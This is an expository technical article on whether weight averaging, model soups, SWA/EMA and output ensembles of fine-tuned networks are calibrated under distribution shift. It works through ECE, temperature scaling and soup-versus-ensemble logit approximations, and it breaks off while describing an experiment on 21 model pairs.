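# Calibration of weight-averaged and weight-interpolated fine-tuned models under distribution shift

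## What is averaged, and what does it mean for the result to be calibrated?

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of examples. For most practical tasks, developers now pretrain a network on a huge, general collection of images or text, then fine-tune it by continuing from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset for one task, such as sorting photographs into categories. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat, so a developer often ends up with several fine-tuned versions of the same network and must either pick one or combine them.

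One way to combine fine-tuned versions of a model is to run every version on each input and average the outputs, which is called an output ensemble. Another is to average each weight across the versions, which produces a single network of the original size. Both methods often raise accuracy. Output ensembles are often also less overconfident on unfamiliar data, meaning that their stated probabilities exceed their actual accuracy by a smaller margin. A gain in accuracy from weight averaging does not show that it also reduces overconfidence.

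The probabilities come from the last step of the computation. For an input x, a classifier with weights θ computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, z = f(x, θ), and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the answer unchanged but raises the confidence to 87%. So two networks can give the same answers with very different confidence. The same formula applies to a language model, where the classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

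### Four kinds of average

Weight interpolation mixes a pretrained network, with weights θ₀, and a fine-tuned version of it, with weights θ₁:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

The interpolated model is the pretrained network at α = 0 and the fine-tuned one at α = 1. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, applied weight interpolation to CLIP, an OpenAI model pretrained on images and captions from the web. CLIP can classify images "zero-shot", without fine-tuning, by checking which of several captions ("a photo of a lemon") fits an image best. They recommend α = 0.5 to users who know nothing about the data on which their model will be used.

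A model soup averages networks that started from the same pretrained weights and went through separate fine-tuning runs, usually with different settings. A uniform soup takes all k of them:

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

One bad run can spoil a uniform soup. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, therefore prefer a greedy soup, which they make as follows:

1. Measure the accuracy of each fine-tuned model on held-out data, which played no part in training.
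2. Sort the models from most to least accurate, and put the first in the soup.
3. Take the next model, average its weights equally with those already in the soup, and measure the held-out accuracy of the result.
4. Keep the new model if accuracy has not fallen. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the list, and return the average of the models kept.

The greedy soup is never less accurate on the held-out data than the best single model. The procedure chooses which models to average by accuracy alone, so it does not select for calibrated probabilities.

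The other weight averages need only one training run. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, starts from a network that has finished most or all of its training. Training then continues with a learning rate (the size of each step) that stays fairly high or goes up and down in cycles. At the end of each pass over the data, or of each cycle, the algorithm adds the current weights w to an equal average of the n sets it has already saved:

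w(SWA) ← (n × w(SWA) + w) / (n + 1)

The idea is that training with large steps moves the weights around the edge of a region of good weights, and their average lands nearer the middle.

An exponential moving average (EMA) also follows one run, but favours recent steps. With a decay factor d, each update is

m(t+1) = d × m(t) + (1 − d) × θ(t+1)

where m is the running average and θ the current weights. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, give 0.9 to 0.9999 as the usual range for d. At d = 0.999, the last thousand steps carry about 63% of the total weight.

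An output ensemble leaves the k networks unchanged and averages either their logits, (f(x, θ₁) + … + f(x, θₖ)) / k, or their softmax probabilities. These two averages do not give the same confidence.

| Method | Training runs on the task | Forward passes per input |
|---|---|---|
| Weight interpolation | 1 | 1 |
| Model soup of k models | k | 1 |
| SWA or EMA | 1 | 1 |
| Output ensemble of k models | k | k |

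A forward pass is one run of the network on one input, and it makes up most of the computation in using a model. An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation to run as one, and all ten have to fit in memory. SWA requires a small amount of extra computation for networks with batch normalization, which include many image networks. Batch normalization layers rescale their inputs using averages collected in training. Those averages do not fit the new weights, so Izmailov and colleagues recompute them with one more pass over the training data.

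Averaging weights can give nearly the same accuracy as averaging outputs, while running only one model instead of several. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 CLIP models on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, and their greedy soup averaged the weights of five. The best single model scored 80.4% on ImageNet and an average of 47.8% on five test sets with a distribution shift. The greedy soup scored 81.0% and 50.8%, and an ensemble that averaged logits scored 81.2% and 50.8%. The uniform soup scored 80.0% on ImageNet, slightly below the best single model, but had the highest accuracy of the four under shift, at 51.5%.

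### When averaging weights works

It is surprising that averaging weights works at all, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For example, suppose a toy network with one input x and two hidden neurons computes v₁ relu(w₁x) + v₂ relu(w₂x), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. If w₁ = v₁ = 1 and w₂ = v₂ = −1, the output is x. Swapping the neurons gives w₁ = v₁ = −1 and w₂ = v₂ = 1, and the output is still x. But averaging the two networks makes all four weights zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

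Networks that start from different random weights run into this problem on a large scale. They may learn similar features, but there is no reason for them to store those features in the same neurons. The usual measure of the damage is the loss barrier. For networks A and B with about equal loss (average error on the training objective), Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, define it as

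max over λ of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½ (L(A) + L(B))

with λ running from 0 to 1. It is the highest point of the loss on the straight line between the two networks, compared with the average of the ends. If it is near zero, every mixture on the line works about as well as the originals.

Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually have almost no barrier between them. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained pairs of networks on photographs, drawings and chest X-rays. Pairs that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet ended up in the same basin, or region of low loss. Pairs that started from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when both networks started from the same random weights. So a shared start is not enough; pretraining must first bring the network to a point from which separate runs stay in the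 same basin. On photographs, two fine-tuned networks ended up 193 units apart in weight space, compared with 815 for two networks trained from scratch. On chest X-rays, the difference was much smaller (200 versus 255). For language models too, a shared pretrained start matters more than any other single factor, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026).

There are exceptions on both sides. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between CLIP models that they had fine-tuned with high learning rates, though these models were also less accurate and the greedy recipe left them out. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reports a more awkward case, in which text classifiers fine-tuned on each of three language tasks fell into clusters with large barriers between them. The clusters corresponded to different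 ways of generalizing, which specially built test sentences revealed. In the other direction, Kiss and colleagues could join networks from different random starts after reordering the neurons of one to match the other, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that enough extra width can make even the reordering unnecessary.

### Calibration and how to measure it

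A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

No finite test set contains enough predictions at exactly 70.0% to check this directly, so researchers sort predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's size:

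ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model classifies 200 images and its predictions fall into three bins:

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 85% | +10 points |
| 60 | 75% | 65% | +10 points |
| 40 | 55% | 60% | −5 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 percentage points. Over all 200 images, mean confidence is 81% and accuracy is 74%, so the model is overconfident by 7 points. The ECE is larger because the third bin is underconfident. That bin's 1 point is added to the ECE, which averages absolute gaps, but subtracted from the overall gap.

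Swapping the two middle columns gives a second model that is 85% confident where it is right 95% of the time, and so on down the table. Its ECE is again 9 points, but it is *under*confident by 7. The first model needs less confidence and the second needs more, but readers can't tell this from the ECE alone. They also need mean confidence and accuracy as separate figures. A low ECE doesn't make a model useful either. A model that put 74% confidence on every answer and was right 74% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help users identify which answers to distrust.

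The number of bins also affects the ECE. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. With more bins, each holds fewer predictions, and chance differences between confidence and accuracy inflate the ECE. The inflation is worst for models with accuracy near 50%, which is common under distribution shift. For one family of image models, Minderer and colleagues found that the more accurate members looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. A small difference in ECE between two models of unequal accuracy is therefore somewhat suspect, and ECE values from different studies are hard to compare.

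The standard remedy for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. A temperature of 2 turns the logits 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier example back into 2, 1 and 0, and confidence drops from 87% to 67%. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order, so the chosen answer and the accuracy never change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property, and that raising the temperature always increases a classifier's uncertainty. T is usually chosen to give the lowest log loss (defined below) on held-out data. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. However, they assumed that the held-out and test data came from the same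 distribution, and a temperature that suits ordinary photographs may not suit sketches.

### Five shifted versions of ImageNet

Most measurements of image models under distribution shift use test sets derived from ImageNet. The model learns from ordinary ImageNet photographs and then faces one of these:

- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh test set, whose makers followed the original procedure for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could.
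- ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches in place of photographs.
- ImageNet-A contains natural photographs from 200 classes that an older network, ResNet-50, got wrong.
- ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.

These shifts do not all affect a model the same way. Wortsman and colleagues cite figures in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* showing that training a new final layer for CLIP on ImageNet raised accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% on ImageNet and from 70.1% to 75.9% on ImageNet-V2. Accuracy fell on the other four shifts, for instance from 88.9% to 84.2% on ImageNet-R. Averaging calibration results over all five shifts can hide such differences.

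### More accurate and just as overconfident

Many studies report log loss and the Brier score alongside ECE or instead of it. The log loss of a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true class. The Brier score is the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the model's probability and the ideal one, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Lower is better for both. Neither needs bins, and only the true probabilities minimize them in expectation. But both depend on accuracy as well as calibration. Minderer and colleagues found both so closely correlated with classification error that they subtracted the part that error predicted before comparing models.

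In a made-up example of this difficulty, a model sorts shifted images into two classes with the same confidence in every answer, so its ECE is the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The first row describes the model before averaging, and the other three show possible outcomes.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 85% | 15 points | 0.68 | 0.465 |
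| More accurate, equally overconfident | 75% | 90% | 15 points | 0.65 | 0.420 |
| More accurate, same confidence | 75% | 85% | 10 points | 0.60 | 0.395 |
| Equally accurate, less confident | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.61 | 0.420 |

In the second row, accuracy and confidence both rise by five points. Log loss and Brier score also improve, but the model is exactly as overconfident as before. The fourth row has the same Brier score as the second, but its improvement comes entirely from better calibration. In the third row, ECE falls by five points only because accuracy rises closer to the model's unchanged confidence.

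Weight averaging could in principle produce any of these rows. Model soups gain accuracy under shift, but Wortsman and colleagues found that they do not improve calibration the way ensembles do. Readers can distinguish the second row from a mixture of the others if a study reports accuracy and mean confidence on the same shifted images, but not if it reports only accuracy and a Brier score.

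## Why do output ensembles become less confident, and when does that help?

An output ensemble that averages probabilities loses confidence whenever its members give different answers. To match it, a weight average would have to lose confidence on the same inputs, although it produces only one set of logits. The proof for the ensemble takes two lines. Let pₘ(k) be the probability that member m gives to class k, and let c be the ensemble's answer, the class with the highest average probability. Then on any input

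ensemble confidence = average over m of pₘ(c)

≤ average over m of maxₖ pₘ(k) = average confidence of the members

The second line holds because no member gives c a higher probability than it gives its own answer. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) builds its analysis on this inequality. The inequality assumes nothing about the training or the data, so it applies to sketches as much as to ordinary photographs.

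If every member gives the same answer, the ensemble is as confident as its members are on average. If some members give a different answer, it is less confident than that average. Suppose two members give "lemon" a probability of 90%, while a third gives "orange" 80% and "lemon" 10%. The members' average confidence is 87%, but the ensemble answers "lemon" with a confidence of only 63%.

### Averaging logits can raise confidence

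There is no such guarantee for an ensemble that averages logits. The simplest case has two classes, A and B, where only the difference between the two logits matters. This difference is called the log-odds. Log-odds of 4 in favour of A mean a probability of 98% for A, and log-odds of −2 mean 12% for A, or 88% for B. Here are two pairs of models:

| Log-odds of the two members | Mean member confidence | Confidence after averaging probabilities | Confidence after averaging logits |
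|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −2 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 4 and 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The first pair disagree about the answer. Averaging either their probabilities or their logits lowers confidence, but averaging logits lowers it much less. The second pair agree, and averaging their logits *raises* confidence by ten points, because probability rises more slowly with log-odds as it approaches 1. Their average log-odds are 2.25, which gives a probability of 90%. Raising the log-odds from 2.25 to 4 adds only 8 points of probability, while lowering them to 0.5 subtracts 28, so the average of the two probabilities is about 80%.

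With two models and two classes, averaging logits never gives lower confidence than averaging probabilities. With three models it can, because one extreme model can cancel out the other two. For example, log-odds of 3, 3 and −6 average to zero, which is a probability of 50%, whereas averaging the three probabilities gives 64%.

*Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) points out that adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Averaging logits therefore means taking a geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to one.

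Averaging logits may still be the better choice for accuracy. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports that ensembles of audio and video models were more accurate when averaging logits than when averaging probabilities, at every ensemble size from two to eight on CREMA-D, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions. Calibrating each model before averaging the probabilities closed part of the gap. But these are accuracy results, and an ensemble could gain accuracy by averaging logits while keeping more of its members' overconfidence. A comparison between a weight average and an ensemble is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states whether the ensemble averaged logits or probabilities.

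### When lower confidence is a fault

Whether lower confidence improves calibration depends on the members. Compared with the average member, an ensemble's overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy) is

ensemble overconfidence = member overconfidence − fall in confidence − gain in accuracy

An ensemble that averages probabilities is never more confident than its members are on average, and it is usually more accurate. Lower confidence and higher accuracy both reduce overconfidence, so averaging helps when the members are overconfident, though it can overcorrect. If the members are already calibrated, the ensemble ends up underconfident.

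Wu and Gales prove that if mean confidence equals accuracy for each member and for the ensemble, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its members are on average, because its mean confidence cannot exceed theirs. If the members are calibrated in this sense and the ensemble is more accurate than their average, the ensemble must be underconfident by at least the gain in accuracy.

Averaging the probabilities of calibrated models can make the ensemble underconfident. Suppose two classes are equally likely to begin with, and two calibrated models using independent evidence each give the same class a probability of 80%. Each model's odds are 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average is still 80%. Networks trained on the same data do not have independent evidence, so the right figure for them would be lower than 94%, though still above 80% if they have learned different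 things. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) treats the general case and shows that averaging can destroy calibration even when every member is perfectly calibrated.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, put a number on the effect for two classes. Let p be the probability a model gives to the first class, and let y be 1 if that class is correct and 0 if not. They define a score

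DC = average of [(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

which is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an equal average of several models, their result comes to

DC(ensemble) = average DC of the members − 2 × average variance of p across the members

The last term is positive whenever two members give different probabilities, even if they agree on the answer. An ensemble of calibrated members therefore has a negative score unless the members are all identical, and the score falls further the more they differ.

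Rahaman and Thiery measured this on CIFAR-100 by training networks on all 50,000 training images and averaging their probabilities, first as trained and then after calibrating each network with its own temperature.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, as trained | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.78 |
| Single networks, after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
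| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.86 |

The ensemble improved calibration when its members were overconfident and made it much worse when they were nearly calibrated. In the second case, the 7.6-point accuracy gain accounts for more than half of the 13.2% calibration error. Log loss alone would not reveal the worse calibration, because it fell from 1.07 to 0.86 while the ECE rose sixfold.

Even in the first case, where calibration improved, averaging probably made many predictions underconfident. The single networks' mean confidence was at most about 81% (their accuracy plus their ECE), and the ensemble's cannot have been higher. Since the ensemble was right 78.4% of the time, it was overconfident by at most about 2 points overall. Its ECE of 5.9% is too large to fit that limit unless many of its predictions were underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery also report that the best temperature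 for an ensemble was below 1 in all their experiments, so the averaged probabilities needed sharpening.

Most of their other experiments combined very little training data with mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Mixup tends to make networks underconfident. With 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), a single network had an ECE of 7.3%. Ensembles of 4, 8 and 15 networks had 12.4%, 13.4% and 13.9%, while their Brier scores steadily improved. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* describes the same problem as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

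These ensembles were still poorly calibrated under distribution shift. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, averaging the outputs of networks trained with mixup raised accuracy from 59.4% to 64.6% but raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.6% to 15.1%.

Other studies show that an ensemble's calibration depends heavily on its members. On CIFAR-100, Wu and Gales found that calibrated members gave an underconfident ensemble for all three types of network they examined. Without temperature scaling, the ensembles' ECE ranged from 1.6% for a deep modern network to 11.6% for LeNet, a small design from the 1990s. By contrast, Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022), in *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, found that averaging the probabilities of ten networks consistently improved calibration on seven datasets about buckling and cracking,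 though none of these tested distribution shift. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) cites Wu and Gales's result in a study of tuning the ensemble as a whole rather than each member alone.

### Why distribution shift favours ensembles

Distribution shift usually makes single networks overconfident, because their accuracy falls faster than their confidence. It also makes them disagree. Training pushes networks towards the same answers on familiar data but constrains them much less on unfamiliar inputs, where chance differences in the starting weights or the order of the training examples can lead to different answers. Averaging the probabilities of networks that disagree lowers confidence, so an ensemble tends to lose the most confidence on shifted data, where its members are usually overconfident.

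*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) established this reputation. The researchers trained ten networks from different random weights for each ensemble. They tested the ensembles on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. They also used Criteo, a dataset of 37 million online advertisements where the task is to predict clicks, and imitated a shift by replacing some of the data about each advertisement with random values. The table gives the median ECE over all shifted versions of each dataset, and the upper quartile, which only the worst quarter exceeded.

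| | Single network | After temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Criteo, median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| Criteo, upper quartile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 14.1% |

On images, the ensembles did better than both alternatives, and their advantage over temperature scaling was largest under severe shift. A temperature fitted on ordinary images applies the same correction to every input, whereas an ensemble's correction grows as its members disagree more. Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether the ensembles did well only because they were bigger, and found that single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or severe shift. Most of the ensembles' benefit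 came from the first five members.

On Criteo, the ensemble had a better Brier score than the single network but a slightly worse ECE, possibly because only about a quarter of the examples are clicks. If nearly all members predict "no click", averaging cannot reduce their confidence, however much their probabilities vary.

These ECE figures do not separate the effect of lower confidence from that of higher accuracy. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) makes it possible to separate them by reporting accuracy and a signed calibration error, which is accuracy minus mean confidence. Subtracting the signed error from accuracy gives mean confidence. The figures below are for a 20-layer network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Each cell compares a single network with an ensemble that averages probabilities, and a negative value in the last column means underconfidence.

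| Level of image corruption | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% → 94.4% | 97.0% → 94.1% | 4.5 → −0.3 points |
| 1 | 87.2% → 90.3% | 95.2% → 90.6% | 8.0 → 0.3 points |
| 3 | 80.5% → 83.8% | 93.3% → 86.5% | 12.8 → 2.7 points |
| 5 | 68.9% → 73.3% | 90.6% → 80.8% | 21.7 → 7.5 points |

From clean images to the most corrupted ones, the single network's accuracy falls by 24 points, but its confidence falls by only 6. Averaging the networks' outputs lowers confidence by 3 points on clean images and by 10 on the most corrupted, while the gain in accuracy grows only from 2 points to 4. At the highest corruption level, about two thirds of the improvement in calibration comes from lower confidence and the rest from higher accuracy. The ensemble is still overconfident by 7.5 points because its members agree on many wrong answers.

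### Do fine-tuned models disagree enough?

The networks in these experiments started from random weights. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network are much more similar to each other. This similarity usually allows their weights to be averaged, but it could also mean that their predictions disagree too little for an output ensemble to help.

Seligmann and colleagues tested this on five classification tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. Three involve images:

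- iWildCam asks for the animal species in photographs from camera traps, and the test photographs come from new locations.
- FMoW asks for the type of building or land use in satellite images from later or earlier years than the training images.
- RxRx1 asks which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received, with test images from new laboratory batches.

For these tasks they fine-tuned image networks pretrained on ImageNet, each with a randomly initialized final layer. For the two text tasks they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to predict whether an online comment is toxic (CivilComments) and how many stars a reviewer not seen in training gave a product (Amazon). The ensembles had five members, except on CivilComments, where they had four. The figures for FMoW and CivilComments are for the region and demographic group, respectively, on which the models were least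 accurate.

| Task, under shift | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 70.8% → 75.2% | 84.8% → 76.7% | 14.0 → 1.5 points |
| FMoW, worst region | 31.0% → 34.2% | 83.6% → 61.3% | 52.6 → 27.1 points |
| RxRx1 | 8.3% → 12.2% | 34.5% → 18.3% | 26.2 → 6.1 points |
| CivilComments, worst group | 42.0% → 41.9% | 77.3% → 76.8% | 35.3 → 34.9 points |
| Amazon | 65.5% → 65.9% | 72.2% → 71.7% | 6.7 → 5.8 points |

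On the image tasks, ensembling removed much of the overconfidence, mostly by lowering confidence. So models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can still disagree enough for an ensemble to help. On the text tasks, confidence fell by only half a point. The members must have given nearly the same answers, including the same wrong ones, since the ensemble was 77% confident but only 42% accurate on the worst group in CivilComments.

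Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text models started so close together that they all ended up in the same region of weight space. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the image networks also shared a starting point, apart from their final layers. The text models received nearly as many updates, with 84,000 on CivilComments compared with 97,000 for the image networks on iWildCam. But their learning rate was between a third and a tenth of that for the image networks, which may have kept them closer together. Both text tasks also used the same architecture, so the failure may be specific to DistilBERT.

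One variant did better on Amazon. It learned a range of plausible values for each weight in the final layers, instead of a single value. These models were more accurate than the ordinary ones but overconfident by 15.4 points, compared with 6.7. Ensembling them reduced the overconfidence to 10.5 points, so ensembles of fine-tuned text models can improve calibration when their members differ enough.

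The image tasks also include an example of overshoot under a real shift. On iWildCam, Seligmann and colleagues ensembled members that used another Bayesian adjustment to the final layer. This adjustment had already cut the members' overconfidence to 5.2 points, and their ensemble was underconfident by 4.6 points.

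## Does averaging weights have the same effect on confidence as averaging outputs?

A soup and an ensemble of the same networks give nearly the same outputs if the networks' weights are close together, which is a common explanation for their similar accuracy. But their outputs still differ slightly, and much of an ensemble's effect on calibration is about as small as that difference. Their similarity therefore does not guarantee that a soup, like an ensemble, becomes less confident where its members disagree.

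Take two networks, A and B, and a single input. Let z(t) be the logit of some class for the network with weights (1 − t)A + tB, so A's own logit is z(0) and B's is z(1). If B's share is α, then

logit ensemble = (1 − α) z(0) + α z(1)

soup = z(α)

On a graph of z against t, the soup is a point on the curve, and the ensemble is a point on the straight line joining the ends of the curve. Expanding both ends around the soup shows how far apart these points are:

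z(0) ≈ z(α) − α z′(α) + ½ α² z″(α)

z(1) ≈ z(α) + (1 − α) z′(α) + ½ (1 − α)² z″(α)

The ensemble gives the first line a weight of 1 − α and the second a weight of α, so the slope terms cancel. This leaves

logit ensemble − soup ≈ α(1 − α)/2 × z″(α)

The soup and the ensemble agree to first order, and their difference depends on how sharply the logits curve along the line between networks A and B. In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues derive an exact formula for this difference, which integrates the curvature from A (t = 0) to B (t = 1) after multiplying it at each point by a weighting factor, the smaller of (1 − α)t and α(1 − t). This factor peaks at the soup (t = α) and integrates to α(1 − α)/2, which reaches its maximum of 1/8 for an equal mixture.

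The argument extends to any number of networks. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the gap shrinks with the square of the largest distance between a member's weights and the average, so halving all the distances cuts the gap to about a quarter.

The same proof works for any smooth output, including probabilities, so to first order a soup matches a logit ensemble and a probability ensemble equally well. Yet these two ensembles can differ a lot in confidence. In the earlier example of two models that agreed on the answer, averaging their probabilities gave 80% confidence and averaging their logits gave 90%.

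Moving the networks closer together doesn't solve this problem. In Rahaman and Thiery's formula, averaging probabilities reduces overconfidence by twice the variance of the members' probabilities. That variance shrinks with the square of the distance between the networks, as the remainder does, so the remainder never becomes negligible next to the reduction in overconfidence. A soup of very similar networks does get part of this reduction. If one member gives a class 52% and the other 48%, both the soup and the ensemble give it about 50%. But those members were already unsure, and the worst overconfidence is in wrong answers given with high confidence.

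Ramé and colleagues use the first-order agreement to explain why weight averaging improves accuracy under distribution shift. Their formula for the expected squared error of a soup of M networks is

bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M + remainder

The variance measures how much a network's prediction changes from one training run to another, and the covariance measures how much two networks' predictions vary together. Averaging helps most when the networks' predictions differ, but the remainder stays small only when their weights are similar. The formula has the same limitation as before, because the gain from averaging and the remainder both shrink with the square of the distance.

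The evidence that soups get this benefit in practice is therefore experimental and concerns accuracy. Ramé and colleagues used DomainBed, a benchmark that tests image classifiers on a kind of image missing from their training data, such as art for a model trained on photographs and clip art. Averaging the weights of 20 networks gave a mean accuracy of 66.8%, compared with 67.1% for averaging their predictions. When the networks started with an already trained final layer, weight averaging gave 67.6% and prediction averaging gave 67.2%.

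*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that averaging the weights of fine-tuned models roughly averages their internal features at each layer. If this held exactly at the last layer, the weight-averaged model would produce the same outputs as a logit ensemble. Even then, averaging the weights would not necessarily lower confidence, because averaging logits can raise it.

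### A soup can be more or less confident than the ensemble

A network with two weights, w and v, can show both outcomes. Its only logit, w × v × x, is the log-odds between two classes. The results below are for equal averages of two such networks at x = 1.

| Networks (w, v) | Their logits | Probability ensemble | Logit ensemble | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) and (4, 1) | 4 and 4 | 98.2% | 4, or 98.2% | 6.25, or 99.8% |
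| (1, 1) and (3, 3) | 1 and 9 | 86.5% | 5, or 99.3% | 4, or 98.2% |

The first two networks give the same output for every input, so neither kind of ensemble changes anything. But averaging their weights gives the network (2.5, 2.5), whose logits are 56% larger than theirs, which is equivalent to applying a temperature of 0.64. At x = 0.25, this raises confidence from 73% to 83%. The formula gives the correct logit gap. Along the line between these networks, the logit is 4 + 9t − 9t², so its second derivative is −18, and one eighth of that is −2.25.

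For the second pair, the logit is (1 + 2t)², which curves upwards with a second derivative of 8. The soup's logit is therefore 1 lower than the logit ensemble's, which makes the soup less confident. But the soup is still almost 12 percentage points more confident than its members are on average, which is impossible for a probability ensemble.

Large networks also multiply weights from successive layers, so their logits can curve in either direction, and the direction can vary across classes and inputs. The derivation does not require the logits to curve in the direction that lowers confidence on shifted data.

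### Comparing the losses

Wortsman and colleagues wanted to know when a soup would be as accurate as a logit ensemble. Accuracy is hard to analyse because it jumps whenever an answer changes, so they compared log losses, with all logits multiplied by a number β (the inverse of the temperature). Their approximation is

L(soup) − L(ensemble) ≈ α(1 − α)/2 × (−C + β²V)

A positive result favours the ensemble. C is the second derivative of the soup's loss with respect to α, so it measures how sharply the loss curves along the line between the networks. V is the variance across classes of the difference between the two networks' logits, averaged over all inputs. The variance weights each class by the probability that the soup gives it.

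The two terms come from the chain rule. The loss curves along the line because log loss is a curved function of the logits and because the logits curve as the weights change. Only the logits' curvature makes the soup differ from the ensemble. C includes both effects, so the formula adds back β²V, the part due to the curvature of log loss. The derivation also assumes that the soup's logits are close to the ensemble's, that the logits' curvature is roughly constant along the line, and that the difference between the two networks' logits approximates the slope at the soup.

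If the soup lies at the bottom of a bowl-shaped region of loss, C is positive and the first term lowers the soup's loss relative to the ensemble's. The second term can only raise it, because a variance can't be negative. This term is small if the two networks have similar logits or if the soup is very confident. For example, if two networks differ by 2 in their log-odds between two classes, with α = ½ and β = 1, the variance term adds 0.125 to the loss difference on an input where the soup's confidence is 50%, but only 0.005 where it is 99%.

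The variance term doesn't depend on the correct labels. If a soup is 99% confident, the term is equally small whether the soup is usually right or usually wrong, so a small variance term doesn't indicate good calibration.

Calibrating models before merging them may make the merged model less accurate. *DisTaC* (2025) reports an experiment with label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme probabilities. Without it, the individual models were strongly overconfident. A little smoothing made them well calibrated, and more made them underconfident, but the merged model's accuracy fell with each increase in smoothing. This is consistent with a variance term that shrinks as confidence rises, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The paper recommends calibrating the merged model instead of the individual models.

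### A test on 21 pairs of models

To test the approximation, Wortsman and colleagues used CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet with three learning rates, two levels of data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and two random seeds. They formed 21 pairs:

- six pairs with different learning rates,
- three with different levels of augmentation,
- six that differed only in the random seed,
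- six that combined a fine-tuned model with the model from which fine-tuning had started.

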